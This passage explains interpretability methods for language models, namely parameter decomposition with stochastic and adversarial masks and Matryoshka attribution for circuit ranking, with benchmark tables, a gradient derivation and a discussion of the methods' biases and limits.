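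### Toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the new method to the earlier toy models and to harder versions of them. Lengths in the table are relative to the correct lengths, so 1 is perfect.

| Toy model | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs stored in 2 numbers | found; length 0.89 | found; length 0.99 |
| 40 inputs stored in 10 numbers | found; length 0.94 | found; length 1.01 |
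| The same two with an extra identity matrix | failed | found |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | found for the input weights | found |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | found, with more errors | found |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | struggled | found |

The results for two and three layers depended on the random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not know, before running the new method, whether the weights that carry the neurons' results to the output contain one mechanism per input or a single large one. The older method had found about 100 parts. The new one found a single mechanism, which they consider more accurate, but no independent answer exists to confirm this.

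The penalty on importance also needs tuning. If it is too weak, several subcomponents count as important for the same input. If it is too strong, importances fall far below 1 and the masked network no longer matches the original. Bushnaq and colleagues report that results are much less sensitive to this setting than they were to k.

### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the 24 non-embedding weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text.

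With this many subcomponents, random masks are a weak test because the effects of removing them tend to cancel. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and removing any one changes a logit by 0.01, raising it for half of them and lowering it for the rest. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 whose removal lowers the logit changes it by 5. Random masks would hardly ever produce this combination during training.

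The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore searches for the worst-case masks, using gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible while keeping each mask between its subcomponent's importance and 1. Training then penalises the change in output caused by these masks as well as by random ones. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both doesn't change the output but removing only one does, so both have to count as important.

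The next table shows the model's loss on new text. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The percentages fall much faster than the loss rises, because most of the improvement in loss comes early in training.

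Adversarial masks did more damage the longer they were optimized. The KL divergence between the masked and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, but say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. An importance of 0 in this model therefore means that most ways of removing the subcomponent do limited harm, although some combinations still ruin the output.

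### One ordering for circuits of every size

Parameter decomposition learns the units and their importance together. Other methods keep familiar units, such as attention heads, and learn only a mask that shows which of them a task needs. Most of these learned masks rely on a penalty for size, so finding circuits of different sizes takes a separate training run for each. *Matryoshka attribution* replaces the penalty with a random size at every step, and learns a single ordering of the units that should work at all sizes. Each unit has a score s, which starts at zero. A training step has four parts:

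1. Choose a random number k between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of units, and a pair of contrasting prompts.
2. Find the constant c for which the masks sigmoid(s + c) add up to k.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, replacing each unit's value with a mixture. The mask gives the share of the unit's own value, and the rest comes from the contrasting prompt.
4. Compute the loss and use its gradient to adjust the scores.

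For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Increasing k raises every mask without changing their order, so each circuit fits inside the next larger one, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

### Why the first step is a gradient score

*Matryoshka attribution* derives the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's score:

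gradient = m(1 − m) × (e − ē)

Here m is the unit's mask. The effect e is the unit's attribution-patching score with its sign reversed, computed in the partly patched model. The term ē is a weighted average of e over all units, and it appears because the masks must add up to k, so raising one lowers the others. The factor m(1 − m) is largest at m = 0.5, so the masks of units near the border of the circuit change fastest during training.

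At the first step all scores are zero, so every mask equals the same fraction, t = k/N, and ē is the plain average. The gradient is then t(1 − t) times a centred gradient-times-input score, meaning the score minus its average over all units. Unlike ordinary attribution patching, this method computes the gradient with every unit set to a mixture of its two values.

The expected first step averages this over all values of k, and therefore over t from 0 (everything patched) to 1 (the original run). Integrated gradients averages along the same kind of path. The difference is the factor t(1 − t), which gives the middle of the path more weight than the ends. For a large number of units, the expected change in the scores is proportional to

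∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · e(t) dt

minus the average of this quantity over all units. The sign depends on whether training minimises a loss or maximises an output.

Because of the weighting, this first step doesn't measure ablation effects exactly. For example, if a unit contributes min(1, 4a) to the output, with a = 1 and a baseline of 0, removing it lowers the output by 1. Gradient times input gives 0 because the function is flat at a = 1. Integrated gradients gives the correct value of 1, but the weighted version gives 0.625 because the slope of 4 occurs only in the first quarter of the path, where the weights are small. A different distribution of k would make the weights equal.

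The result for integrated gradients holds for plain gradient descent, but most of the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant. If that constant is tiny, the first step depends only on the sign of e − ē. The constant mattered in practice when the units were single neurons. On an addition task, training with the usual value of 10⁻⁸ never matched integrated gradients at finding small circuits, even when run for longer. Raising the constant to 10⁻² solved the problem.

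### Results on the circuit benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method locates circuits. It keeps the highest-ranked 0.1 percent of units, then 0.2 percent, and so on up to 100 percent, and replaces the others with their values from a contrasting prompt. At each size, it measures how far the logit of the right answer exceeds that of the contrasting prompt's answer. It rescales this margin so that the intact model scores 1 and the fully patched model scores 0. The method's result is the area under the resulting curve.

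When the units were edges, the Matryoshka method scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, which uses secret test data, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The next table compares methods on a validation set, using attention heads and MLP layers as the units and averaging results over 12 combinations of task and model. Compactness is a second measure, explained below.

| Method | Passes through the model per task | Benchmark score | Compactness |
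|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of single units | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Best earlier learned mask | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka without learning | 500 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

(The passes are forward passes for exact patching, and backward passes for the rest.)

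On the indirect-object task, gradient times input scored about 0.25 in three of the four models, which is about what a random ordering scores. The version without learning scored almost the same as integrated gradients, as the proof suggests. The gain over integrated gradients therefore came from the later steps, in which the masks differ between units and each gradient depends on what the current circuit already contains. Exact patching, which measures each unit's effect alone, did worse than integrated gradients here.

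The Matryoshka ordering differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly in how it ranked MLP layers, and hardly differed in how it ranked attention heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had likewise found that attribution patching was often accurate for attention outputs but not for MLP outputs.

*Matryoshka attribution* itself points out two flaws in the benchmark score. The margin has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others. A score of 5.6 means the rescaled margin, which is 1 for the intact model, averaged about 5.6 over the range of sizes. A circuit can score this high by leaving out units that lower the right answer's logit, even though those units are part of how the model works. The Matryoshka method trains on the same margin, so part of its lead probably comes from exaggerating the model's behaviour rather than reproducing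 it.

The other flaw is that the area depends mostly on large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the units take up half of the size axis, and a random ordering gets its area of 0.25 there only because the curve has to reach 1 when nothing is patched.

Compactness avoids both problems. It measures how often the right answer beats the alternative, a rate that cannot exceed 100 percent, and it uses a logarithmic scale for size, which gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, the Matryoshka method's lead over integrated gradients shrinks to 0.48 against 0.47. With other kinds of units, the method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind. More frequent sampling of small values of k put it ahead but lowered the benchmark score.

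### Training on gradients or on interventions

Gradient scores take one forward and one backward pass per example, and a predictor such as ShadowLLM's can then train on the stored scores without running the language model again. Training on interventions needs a forward and a backward pass at every training step, plus another pair for each step of any adversarial search. Even so, the Matryoshka method needed only 500 training steps for heads and layers, and 5,000 for edges. Masking is faster than testing one unit at a time because a mask intervenes on all the units together, and the backward pass computes a gradient for each one.

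However, those 500 steps produce only one ordering for a whole task, which would not be enough for contextual sparsity. *Matryoshka attribution* suggests training a network, like the importance networks in parameter decomposition, to produce scores for each prompt, but does not try it. None of these papers trains the same predictor once on gradient scores and once on interventions, so the effect of the training target alone remains unmeasured.

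Learned importance also depends on which ablations the training uses. Parameter decomposition shrinks weights towards zero, while the Matryoshka method blends in values from another prompt. The direction of patching can also make a large difference. In the benchmark, exact patching scored 1.15 when values from the contrasting prompt replaced those in the original run, but 0.28, hardly better than random, in the opposite direction. Partial and complete ablations can also give different results. If a unit contributes a(1 − a) to the output and a = 1, removing it completely changes nothing, but halving it raises the output by 0.25. The unit would therefore appear important in training with partial masks but not in training with complete removals.

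The penalty on importance creates a bias of its own. Suppose removing a fraction d of a subcomponent raises the loss by e · d², and the penalty is 0.1 times the importance g. With random masks, the expected total is

e(1 − g)²/3 + 0.1g

If e = 1, this is lowest at g = 0.85, although the network needs the whole subcomponent. If e is below 0.15, it is lowest at g = 0, so a small but real effect disappears. More training data would not correct these errors, just as it would not correct the bias in a first-order score.

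Redundancy can also make the learned importances misleading. If the output is min(1, a + b) and both units are 1, importances of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both preserve it. When p is below 1, the penalty is lower for these two solutions than for an equal split, and which of the two is learned depends on chance. A reader could then conclude that the model doesn't use the other unit. The predictor may also lack information it needs. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that whether a subcomponent matters may depend on later layers, which their small networks have no access to, so some subcomponents would count as important when they are not.

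Gradient scores are always the same for a given model and data, whereas training results can vary between runs. On hard science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, one Matryoshka run had a benchmark score of 2.99, but the average of three runs was 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaged over all tasks, the standard deviation was only 0.04. Some variants also failed completely on a single task. One variant, which used plain gradient descent with masks of exactly 0 or 1 and a cruder gradient, scored 0.25 on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, no better than a random ordering, but 1.78 on the same task in GPT-2.
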